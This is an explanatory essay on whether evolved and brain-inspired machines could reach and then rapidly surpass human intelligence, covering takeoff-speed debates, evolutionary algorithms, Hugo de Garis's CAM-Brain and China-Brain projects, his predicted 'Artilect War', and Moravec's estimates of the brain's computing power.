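# Whether evolved and brain-inspired machines could quickly surpass human intelligence

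## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

Two routes to machine intelligence start from biology. One imitates evolution. A computer generates many candidate designs, keeps those that perform best, varies them and repeats. The other imitates the brain, borrowing anything from a general idea about neurons to the complete wiring of one person's brain. Since the 1960s, some researchers have predicted that such routes will lead to machines as intelligent as humans, and that these machines will soon afterwards far surpass us. The best-known of these researchers is Hugo de Garis, who spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to evolve an "artificial brain" in electronic hardware.

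That prediction combines two claims. The first is that a given route can reach human-level intelligence, and the second is that a machine at that level would quickly go far beyond it. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people who argue for the first often treat the second as following from it.

### Reaching human level and passing it

The human brain is evidence for the first claim, because it shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence and that natural selection can produce such a system. We do not yet know whether engineers can do the same with the computing power, data and knowledge of the brain that they are likely to have. Test results and estimates of how much computation a brain performs or evolution used bear directly on this question.

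None of that settles the second claim, and nobody has observed a mind far above the human level that could serve as an example. The useful evidence is about how much improvement AI researchers get for each unit of effort, whether that return falls as the easy ideas run out, and how much of the work would still have to wait for experiments, chips and electricity after machines had taken over the thinking.

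In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A route to human-level intelligence gets only as far as AI. To reach AI++, Chalmers's argument needs two further premises, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that.

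The usual argument for the last step comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected the first such machine to use a very large artificial neural net, guessed that it would cost only about twice as much as a machine of ordinary human intellect, and thought it more likely than not to appear within the twentieth century.

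The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. The argument is weaker on speed. Good describes what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next, but he leaves open how long each round takes and whether each is harder than the last. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His objection does not rule out human-level machines.

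Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out, instead calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The difference matters when comparing forecasts. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. A takeoff lasting decades would fit his longer figure and would be slow under either scheme.

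The speed of takeoff may also depend on the route. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared AI written from scratch, AI based loosely on principles of the brain, and a simulation of one particular person's brain. Eth thought that AI written from scratch could take off very fast, but that a simulated brain was quite unlikely to come near that speed, because the brain's messy architecture might limit how quickly anyone could improve it. A simulated brain could also get ahead by running faster. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that such minds might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, so a year of thought would take less than nine hours. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, but a researcher working at that pace could still make the next advance come much sooner, so a slow start would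 not guarantee a slow takeoff.

### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them with a fitness function, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. A candidate can be anything a computer can represent and test, such as a string of bits, a program or the layout of a circuit. The method began in the 1950s, and by the mid-1990s, according to Altenberg (2016) in *Evolutionary Computation*, it had become an academic field with its own journals and conferences.

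A toy problem shows the procedure. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, and its fitness is the number of 1s in it. Only one of the 256 possible strings has the top fitness of 8. The program starts with four random strings. In each generation it picks the two fittest, makes two copies of each, flips one randomly chosen bit in every copy, and discards the old strings.

| Generation | Population, with scores | Average | Two best |
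|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001000 (2), 11010010 (4), 00100110 (3), 00000001 (1) | 2.5 | 11010010, 00100110 |
| 2 | 11110010 (5), 01010010 (3), 00100111 (4), 00100010 (2) | 3.5 | 11110010, 00100111 |
| 3 | 11111010 (6), 11110000 (4), 01100111 (5), 00000111 (3) | 4.5 | 11111010, 01100111 |

Half of the eight mutations lowered the score because the program picks each bit at random. The score improves because selection discards the harmful mutations. Improvement also gets harder near the maximum score. Once a string has seven 1s, seven of the eight possible flips make it worse.

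Many versions also recombine parents. If the program swaps the last three bits of the two best strings in generation 3, it gets 11111111, the perfect string, and 01100010. The computer scientist John Holland's genetic algorithm, which *Evolutionary computation* (1998) describes briefly, combines mutation with this kind of "cross-over". It also selects less strictly than the toy program. Each string leaves a random number of offspring, with an average proportional to its fitness. In generation 1 the best string holds 4 of the population's 10 points, so it would leave an average of 1.6 of the next four strings, and the worst would leave 0.4. Weak strings therefore sometimes reproduce, which preserves variety that may be useful later.

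Counting 1s is an unusually easy problem because every correct bit raises the score by itself. Experience with harder problems has been less encouraging. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, the introduction to a set of articles in the journal *Zygon*, reports that evolutionary methods generally give satisfactory results only after a great deal of tuning, and that programmers must tailor them to the problem. This matters for whether such methods could lead to human-level intelligence, because people have to supply the encoding and the fitness function, and nobody has a fitness function for general intelligence that is both quick to compute and hard to satisfy with a trick.

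Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to find the connections, weights or learning rules of neural networks. Evolvable hardware uses them to configure the circuits of reprogrammable chips.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

An artificial neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a simple function to the total. With two inputs, the output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where the *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s the weights and *b* the constant. A common choice for *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This is a crude model of a nerve cell, which fires when the combined signals reaching it through its synapses are strong enough.

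A neural network connects many of these neurons, usually in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Once the layout is fixed, the weights determine what the network does. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights or more, too many to choose by hand.

Gradient descent finds a neural network's weights by computing how each one affects the error and adjusting them all to reduce it. Suppose a single neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, two weights of 0.5 and no constant. Its output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 2.25. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which is −6 for the first and −3 for the second. Raising either weight slightly will therefore reduce the error, and the first has twice the effect. The training program multiplies each slope by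 a small number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight, which gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.65. The output is now 2.25 and the squared error 0.56. A second step brings the output to about 2.63 and the squared error down to 0.14.

In a network with many layers, backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, finding a slope for every weight in a single pass. To train a language model, a program has the network predict the next word or word fragment in a text, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text.

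Each gradient step therefore uses a separate direction for every weight, while the evolutionary algorithm in the earlier example had only one score per string. But gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. A pass-or-fail result, such as whether a program runs or whether a robot crossed the room, has no slope to compute directly. An evolutionary algorithm can use such a result as its score without needing a slope.

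### Degrees of brain inspiration

"Brain-inspired" is a loose term. Brad Aimone, who works on neuromorphic computing at Sandia National Laboratories, complains in an earlier version of *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that for too long people could find some justification in the brain's complexity for "their toy ideas of how cognition works". It helps to arrange the designs by how much they take from the brain.

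The loosest connection is analogy. Ordinary deep learning, the training of many-layered networks by gradient descent, belongs in this category, as do language models. Some neuroscientists see a closer connection. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, traces the whole lineage of deep learning to neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logical gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned that model into a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the layered organisation of the visual cortex, which Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun adapted into networks for recognising images. The paper also traces attention, the mechanism by which language models give more weight to the relevant parts of a text, to the way the cortex allocates its resources. The argument is much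 stronger for image networks than for attention, which in its present form grew largely out of work on machine translation.

Zador and colleagues also describe how today's largest models differ from animals. The models learn mostly from fixed collections of data, while animals learn by acting on the world. Most of the models stop learning when training ends, and the energy and data they need limit who can build them.

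A designer can go further and borrow a specific mechanism from the brain, such as predictive coding. In this theory, each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes only the prediction errors up to the next level. The physiological evidence is still disputed, but an engineer can build the mechanism into a network and test whether it helps.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain in hardware. Their circuits work like networks of neurons, usually with sparse pulses and with memory placed beside computation. They are hard to place on a single scale of how closely machines imitate the brain, because the chip does not determine what runs on it. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) includes pulse-based versions of the transformer, the network design behind language models, and a detailed brain simulation could run on an ordinary supercomputer. The appeal of these chips is mostly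 efficiency, so they might make human-level intelligence cheaper to run without helping anyone learn how to build it.

A machine could also be built to learn by the brain's own principles, once someone has worked out what they are. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is the main source of human intelligence. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes points out that dozens of theories about the cortex's layers contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are still toy models. Eth calls roughly the same approach "neuromorphic AGI", but the term doesn't refer to neuromorphic chips.

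Whole brain emulation would copy the brain most closely. Its proponents would scan a particular brain and use the scan to build and run a computer model with enough internal detail to behave as that brain would. According to Eth, brain-like AGI demands more conceptual understanding, while emulation demands more knowledge of detail and probably more hardware. Researchers could in principle emulate a brain without ever learning why it is intelligent. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats the recording of neural activity, the reconstruction of the brain's wiring and the hardware for simulation separately. Neuroscientists have mapped every connection in the brain of a fruit fly, but a wiring map alone does not show how the connections behave.

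The answer depends on whether language models count as brain-inspired. If they do, existing machines strongly support the first claim. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that language models pass professional examinations, write working code and solve open problems in mathematics, but stress that AI still cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. If language models do not count, the brain-inspired machines built so far are far less capable, and the case for the first claim rests on the existence of the brain and the hope of understanding it.

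The second claim also changes. Forecasters can extrapolate from language models' public record of improvement, and most arguments that these models will lead to a fast takeoff rely on AI speeding up AI research. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the danger comes from a brain-like design that, once found, would need little computing power and little further research to reach superintelligence, so takeoff would probably be sharp even without recursive self-improvement. Because this forecast concerns a different kind of machine, the steady progress of language models is only weak evidence for or against it. Brain-like AGI has no comparable record because nobody has built it.

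## Hugo de Garis and the evolved artificial brain, 1989–2010

Hugo de Garis, an Australian, moved from theoretical physics into AI. He led a group at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, from 1993 to 2000, and later worked in Brussels, Utah and China. During the same years he forecast that people would fight a world war over whether to build artificial brains far more intelligent than themselves.

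### From stick legs to a billion neurons

In the late 1980s de Garis began evolving small neural networks. Earlier attempts had used constant inputs and outputs. He let them change over time, and his first success was a network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk, as he and Michael Korkin recall in *An artificial brain* (2001). Korkin was the engineer whose company, Genobyte, later built de Garis's hardware.

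De Garis next evolved a set of networks for Lizzy, a simulated animal with four legs. Each network, or module, did one job, such as walking straight, turning left or pecking at food. To change behaviour, the program fed the outputs of one module into the inputs of the next. Other modules detected signals from the surroundings, so Lizzy could approach prey or a mate and run from a predator. De Garis wrote in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* in 1996 that virtually every network he tried to evolve had evolved successfully. He thought that if a dozen modules could control a simple animal, tens of thousands might make a brain.

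De Garis's main argument for evolution was what he called its "complexity independence". As long as the fitness scores keep rising, it doesn't matter how complicated the candidates become or whether anyone understands them, so people could build systems that nobody could design. The method still requires a suitable fitness function, and he had none for a whole brain. He planned to have people divide the brain into modules and write a fitness function for each.

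At first, each new module slowed Lizzy down on de Garis's Macintosh, and the practical limit was about a dozen. On a visit to George Mason University in 1992, he heard about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can change by loading a string of bits. A computer could mutate that string and test the resulting circuit at electronic speed. He began promoting the idea as "evolvable hardware". In 1993 he set his group at ATR the goal of building a billion-neuron brain by 2001, at a time when most neural networks had tens or hundreds of neurons.

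The 1996 paper gives the arithmetic behind that date. A workstation needed 4.6 days to evolve a network of four neurons. The CAM-8, a special-purpose machine from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would need 50 seconds. De Garis assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each grow sixteenfold in eight years, which gave him a machine 256 times faster. Ten such machines could evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion in about 19 months. He added that the estimates left out "the necessary human thinking time".

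### How the CAM-Brain Machine worked

CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state at every tick of a clock according to its own state and those of its neighbours. De Garis used such a grid as a space in which neural circuits could grow. His first version needed 11,000 handwritten rules in two dimensions and more than 160,000 in three, far too many to build into a chip. In 1996 his group devised a much simpler version, which de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. De Garis and Korkin's later article gives the fullest account of how a module grew:

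1. **Placing the neurons.** Each module occupied a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824 in all. A string of 91,008 bits, the module's "chromosome", determined its circuit. Some of these bits decided where the neurons went. There was room for one neuron in every block of 12 cells, which allowed at most 1,152.
2. **Growing the connections.** Every cell had six growth bits, one for each face. At the first tick, a neuron turned each neighbouring cell into the start of an axon, which carries signals out, if the bit on that face was 1, or a dendrite, which carries signals in, if it was 0. At later ticks, an empty cell touching an axon or dendrite joined it if the bit on the touching face was 1. After several hundred ticks the branches had filled the available space.
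3. **Sending signals.** A signal was a single bit. It travelled along an axon until it reached a point where the axon had run into a dendrite, which served as a synapse, and then followed the dendrite to a neuron. There it added 1 to a counter or subtracted 1, depending on another bit in the chromosome. The neuron fired when the counter exceeded a threshold, usually 2, and the counter went back to zero. Three positive signals would make a neuron fire, but three positive signals and one negative would not.
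4. **Scoring and selection.** The machine fed test inputs to the module and scored how closely its output over time matched a target. It did this for a population of about 100 circuits, bred from the best, and repeated the process for several hundred generations.
5. **Assembling the brain.** The machine copied the winning circuit into memory and started on the next module, up to a limit of 64,000. People specified how the modules connected. The machine then ran the brain by loading each module in turn, updating 130 billion cells a second.

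The hardware consisted of 72 FPGAs, each holding 192 cells of the cube. De Garis and his co-authors usually said that evolving a module took about a second, but their own figures suggest that the longest runs took more time. Testing 60,000 circuits for 1,000 ticks each requires 829 billion cell updates, which would have taken 69 minutes on the CAM-8 and about six seconds on the new machine.

The largest brain the machine could store, with 64,000 modules, was too big to run at the speed the team said a robot needed. According to the technical report, controlling a robot required 50 to 100 cycles per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 cycles a second. The machine could exceed that rate with 10,000 modules. With 64,000, its 130 billion updates a second came to only about 147 for each cell.

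### The human bottleneck

Before the machine could evolve a module, someone had to decide the module's function, inputs, output and connections to other modules. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for this, which meant 32,000 hours of human work for 64,000 modules. The machine could evolve all of them in under 18 hours at one second each, or in less than five days at six seconds each.

Making evolution 100 times as fast would therefore have saved less than a day on a two-year project. De Garis and colleagues predicted that the bottleneck would become "human creativity lag". They estimated that four people could specify 32,000 modules in two years. The later article doubled the number of modules but quadrupled the team to 16, because it implicitly assumed that each person would spend 1,000 hours a year on the task instead of 2,000. A million modules would take 500,000 hours, or about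 250 people working 1,000 hours a year for two years. De Garis treated this as a management problem, with senior "brain architects" handing out specifications to "evolutionary engineers" around the world.

The half-hour estimate was probably optimistic too, because it left no time for second attempts, and the technical report warned that not all modules evolve as their designers wish. The estimate also assumed that someone could divide an animal's behaviour into tens of thousands of small jobs and state the correct output for each. The report called the brain's architecture probably the biggest challenge, and the team had not yet designed it.

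Much of the work on movement would have been done outside the CAM-Brain Machine. The brain was to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten with 23 motors, and testing thousands of gaits on a real robot would have been too slow. The team planned to evolve the movements in commercial simulation software, then give the results to the machine as targets. For these modules, the fast hardware would only have learned to reproduce a solution that slower software had already found.

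Complexity independence therefore held within each module but not for the brain as a whole. Evolution could design circuits of a thousand neurons, but people still had to design the organisation of the 64,000 circuits, on a scale that nobody had attempted.

### What the evolved modules could do

The technical report describes a series of single modules, all of which the team evolved in software simulations before the machine was ready.

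| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Give a 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 outputs correct after about 20 generations |
| Produce 30 zeros, 20 ones and 20 zeros | Perfect after about 150 generations, later 50 |
| Produce five alternating blocks of zeros and ones | Weighted score of 95.7% after about 100 generations |
| Distinguish two regular pulse patterns | 48 more ones for one pattern than for the other over 90 ticks |
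| Detect a line moving down a 12 × 12 grid | 35 more ones for the line than for random dots over 90 ticks |

These were real successes for such a restricted kind of circuit. In the first task, 15 of the 16 errors came from the delay before signals reached the output. De Garis and colleagues were proudest of the line detector, which they compared to the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. The comparison goes too far, because those cells respond to lines at particular angles, while the team tested its module only against random dots. A circuit that responded to any regular input might have passed this test.

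Modules had more trouble with long outputs. In one experiment, the best evolved circuit followed an arbitrary target curve fairly well for a limited time, then drifted away. De Garis and Korkin called this limit the module's "evolvable capacity". To get round it, they proposed cutting long behaviours into slices and evolving a separate module for each. That would have given the human designers still more modules to specify and connect.

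The one-bit signals may have been part of the problem. De Garis had used eight- to ten-bit signals in his doctoral work, with what he described as remarkable results, but gave them up to fit the circuits onto the available chips. The report acknowledged that this might have made the modules harder to evolve.

### Thompson's tone-discriminating circuit

The best-known result in evolvable hardware came from Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. The circuit used 10 × 10 cells on an FPGA from the same Xilinx family that de Garis chose, and Thompson gave it no clock. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the incoming waves, because the chip's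 components react many thousands of times faster than the tones change.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations and tested every candidate on the physical chip. After about 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, he had a circuit that performed the task. Only about a third of the 100 cells affected its performance. Some of those had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They presumably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or some other physical side effect that a designer would try to eliminate.

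This is good evidence that evolution can find circuits outside the range of normal engineering, but Thompson's circuit had adapted to one piece of silicon under particular conditions. It worked reliably only within the range of about ten degrees Celsius in which it had evolved, and it performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, although further evolution restored its performance. De Garis's cells were digital and ran to a clock, so his circuits should have behaved identically on any copy of the machine, but they could not exploit the physics of the chip as Thompson's did.

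Neither project came close to showing that evolvable hardware could produce general intelligence. An engineer with a clock signal could easily solve Thompson's task, and Thompson had an exact measure of success. De Garis could evolve modules far faster, but he too needed to know the right output in advance.

### Did the kitten ever run?

In the abstract of a 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons by 2001. The same abstract describes a brain of 10,000 modules with roughly 100 neurons each, or about one million in total. The targets and dates then changed as follows.

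| Date of statement | Neurons | Modules | Expected date for the kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 billion by 2001 | 10,000 in the first brain | Modules installed in 1998 |
| December 1998 | Up to 40 million | 32,000 | Brain built in 1999 |
| January 1999 | 40 million | 32,000 | "Within a couple of years" |
| 2001 | 75 million | 64,000 | In about two years |

The January 1999 figures come from Bashor's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999), a report on de Garis's visit to a California laboratory. De Garis said he would count the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour.

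The later neuron counts measure storage capacity. Each module could have up to 1,152 neurons, so 32,768 modules give 37.7 million, which the team rounded up to 40 million. Doubling the number of modules that the memory could hold raised the count to 75 million. According to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, the 2001 edition of the Guinness Book of World Records named the machine the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", with 74.5 million neurons. Nobody had yet specified, evolved and connected the 64,000 modules that would have made it a working brain.

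De Garis left ATR for Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. His own account of what followed appears in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, which Damien Broderick posted in 2002. Starlab bought a machine for half a million dollars and received it that summer. The building's wiring and air-conditioning could not handle it, and switching it on often cut the power. It worked properly after a move to a new building. By then, de Garis wrote, Starlab had not paid the full price, and the hardware's designer switched the machine off over the internet. In February 2001, ATR closed the laboratory where the project had begun, and Starlab went bankrupt in June.

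De Garis saw his machine run for only about a month. He called its speed "breath taking" and insisted it had met its specifications. He thought three of the four existing machines, the ones in Japan and Europe, were probably sitting unused.

The kitten almost certainly never ran under an evolved brain. In 2001 de Garis and Korkin still estimated that this was about two years away, with 64,000 modules yet to evolve, and the machine at Starlab stopped within months. De Garis's 2002 account defends the project at length but does not mention a working kitten, which would be a very odd omission if there had been one. The last CAM-Brain paper, de Garis and Korkin's *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2002), still has "real-time robot control" in its subtitle.

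The closures explain why the project ended when it did, but not why it was so far from its goal after eight years. Even with secure funding, de Garis would have needed thousands of hours of design work to find out whether large numbers of modules could work together.

### The China-Brain Project

De Garis tried again in China, with a grant of 3 million yuan in 2008. According to *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, by October the project had a four-year budget of 10.5 million yuan, about 20 people and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules. The team replaced the one-bit cellular automaton with a more conventional neural network and evolved both its connections and their weights. The brain's body would be NAO, a waist-high commercial robot with 25 motors.

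The first results were in image recognition. The team photographed six people from five angles each. It evolved a module to recognise one person, using three pictures of that person and three of each of two others. The module then responded correctly to the two remaining pictures of the first person. Another module, evolved to detect shoes, rejected faces about 95% of the time. Two test pictures are too few to say much about accuracy, and shoes are easy to tell from faces. But the results show that the new network could learn from photographs, which had never been tried with the old modules.

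More of the system was now built without evolution. The robot came with motion software, so the team decided to use that for its hundreds of movements. The team also expected to buy standard software for converting speech to text and back. It wanted a casual observer to feel that the robot "has a brain behind it", though much of what the observer saw would have come from conventional programs.

De Garis retired in 2010 (Danaylov, *Hugo de Garis on AI*, 2012), a year before the project was due to end. *The China Brain Project* (2011), a chapter by de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, still describes the project as an effort to build a brain from tens of thousands of evolved modules. People still had to choose every module's job and design the architecture, which had also been the obstacle in Kyoto.

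### From bit flips to superintelligence

De Garis made his forecast before his artificial brain existed, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989. "Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect", and he expected people to build artilects within one or two human generations. Their electronic signals would travel about a million times faster than signals in neurons, and they could add components and redesign themselves, while our genes fix the plan of our brains. Better machines would redesign themselves better and faster, until they reached a "take-off point" beyond which we would seem to them as mice seem to us. This is Good's intelligence explosion with an evolutionary mechanism, in which the machine tries random changes on itself and keeps the ones that work.

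De Garis noticed a difficulty with that mechanism. If a machine changes the parts of itself that judge what counts as an improvement, it is unclear what it would use to judge the change. He suggested that the only test might be survival, as in biology. But many organisms survive very well without becoming more intelligent, so selection for survival might not lead to superintelligence. De Garis used this difficulty to argue that humans could not control artilects, but it also weakens his case for a rapid rise in intelligence.

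To support the forecast, he later estimated that the human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ connections per neuron and about 10 bits a second per connection. Other researchers' estimates vary widely. For the machine, he imagined an asteroid-sized computer that stored one bit on each atom and switched each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. With the 10⁴⁰ atoms he mentioned in 1996, it would perform 10⁵⁵ bit flips a second, the figure in *An artificial brain*.

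The ratio of the two numbers is 10³⁹. De Garis and Korkin give it as "a trillion trillion trillion", which is 10³⁶, a thousand times too small. In a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, *The Artilect War*, de Garis lowered the asteroid's figure to 10⁵², which makes the ratio 10³⁶. The error doesn't affect the argument, because either ratio is enormous.

The inference from these numbers to intelligence is much weaker. Simulating one signal at a synapse might take thousands or millions of bit flips rather than one. Even if it took a million, the ratio would still be 10³⁰ or more. De Garis also expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020. Commercial memory is still far from that, which affects his predicted date more than the principle.

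A computer with a large capacity for flipping bits still needs a program for thinking. De Garis acknowledged this in the 2008 paper, where he wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain works, which neuroscientists would gain with better tools. He may be right, but his forecast then depends on a scientific discovery, and nobody can calculate the date of that discovery from the number of atoms in an asteroid. The forecast therefore did not rest on the CAM-Brain Machine, which would have contributed little to the discovery.

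If neuroscientists did make the discovery, the extra hardware would matter a great deal, since an artificial brain could at least run faster and hold more memory. But de Garis had no estimate of how much intelligence each increase in hardware would add, so we cannot infer from his ratio how far beyond the human level a machine would go, or how quickly.

### The predicted war

De Garis expected the prospect of artilects to divide humanity. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, and "Terrans" (he wrote "Terras" in 1989) would oppose them for fear of extermination. He later added "Cyborgs", who would want to become artilects themselves. He predicted that the Terrans would eventually decide to kill the Cosmists before it was too late, that the Cosmists would prepare for the attack, and that billions of people would die in the resulting war in the second half of this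 century.

De Garis predicted the number of deaths by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars, with about 1 million dead, through the First World War, with 20 million, and the Second, with 50 to 100 million. Three selected wars are a poor basis for a trend, and their death tolls are not evidence of whether people would fight over AI. He cited votes at his own talks as evidence of division. Audiences usually split between 60–40 and 40–60 on whether to build artilects, but raising a hand at a lecture does not show that someone would be willing to kill over the question.

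The war also requires a slower takeoff than the one de Garis described in 1989. In the 2008 paper, household robots improve every year, people watch the gap in intelligence narrow, political parties form and violence grows. He told the interviewer Bruno Bayley that people would become alarmed "before the machines get really smart". If machines redesigned themselves into superintelligences within days or months, the two sides would have little time to organise. He could without contradiction predict a long approach to human level followed by a sudden rise, but then the war would have to happen during the approach, when the danger was still hypothetical.

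De Garis told Bayley that it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at the present level. In his 2005 book he sided with the Cosmists, though he feared that his grandchildren would die in the war.

### How others responded

De Garis acknowledged that his work was outside the mainstream, and in 1999 he called the laboratory where he worked "a bit fringey". He and Korkin also recalled strong early scepticism about the neuron counts. Journalists tended to treat those counts as a measure of progress. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999), for example, contrasted the planned 40 million neurons with the few hundred that most specialists were using.

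The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who later joined the China-Brain Project, was more discriminating. His website carries an admiring profile from about 2001, *Hugo de Garis*, which credits the machine with the power of 10,000 ordinary computers on its particular task. The profile identifies the fitness function as the main limitation, because the user must specify exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs. Nobody can specify these for learning to deal with other people, for instance. This problem is more fundamental than the shortage of designers, because even with unlimited staff, de Garis would have had no target outputs to give them for many of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

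The same profile quotes de Garis as saying that "real AI" was still many decades away and would probably have to wait until scientists could scan the brain. It describes his politics as much less convincing than his engineering. It suggests that any future world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, treated *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse in technological form, alongside the work of other writers who predicted superhuman machines. Like a religious apocalypse, it has a corrupt or limited present, a final conflict between two camps and the arrival of godlike beings. De Garis drew some of these parallels himself, describing Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" and saying that its followers would feel they were building gods.

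## Whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to build, 1976–2012

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of how minds work. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who have some of both, should be able to do the same, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976, David Chalmers set it out as premises in 2010, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined it in detail in 2012. The argument does not depend on de Garis's machines or any other particular design, so if it works, it supports human-level AI by whatever method engineers choose.

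### Moravec's case from animals and aircraft

Moravec wrote *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) while he was a student of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. He pointed out that octopuses and people descend from a creature with little more than a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses also evolved large brains. In one film, an octopus repeatedly probed a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, retreating to its lair between attempts, then pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. Crows and ravens often outwit people, he added, and birds do some of their learning with parts of the brain that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that evolution had produced intelligence several times, so it need not be as difficult to build as people assumed.

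He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Flight was extremely difficult with weak engines but fairly easy with strong ones, and within a few decades aircraft far surpassed birds. He thought AI was still at the stage of weak engines.

To estimate the shortfall, Moravec assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, managed at most about 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, which he called "about a million". A separate calculation based on the human visual system gave 1.6 million, which he then cut tenfold to allow for work a computer might skip. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars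 would buy enough hardware for human equivalence by about 1986.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the available computing power. He also thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. He objected that animals have neural nets because neural nets can evolve, which does not make them the best design. He added that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on much simpler organisms. If anything, this supports Moravec's argument, because an engineer would not have to repeat the early work.

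### Putting a number on the brain

Moravec's later estimates are based on the retina, one of the few parts of the nervous system that researchers understood well enough to compare with a program. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

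The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by neuron count instead of volume and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). With the neuron counts in the 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the same method gives only 10¹². Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

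Moravec predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. This hardware forecast was good, since consumer graphics cards already perform roughly that many arithmetic operations a second on work that suits them.

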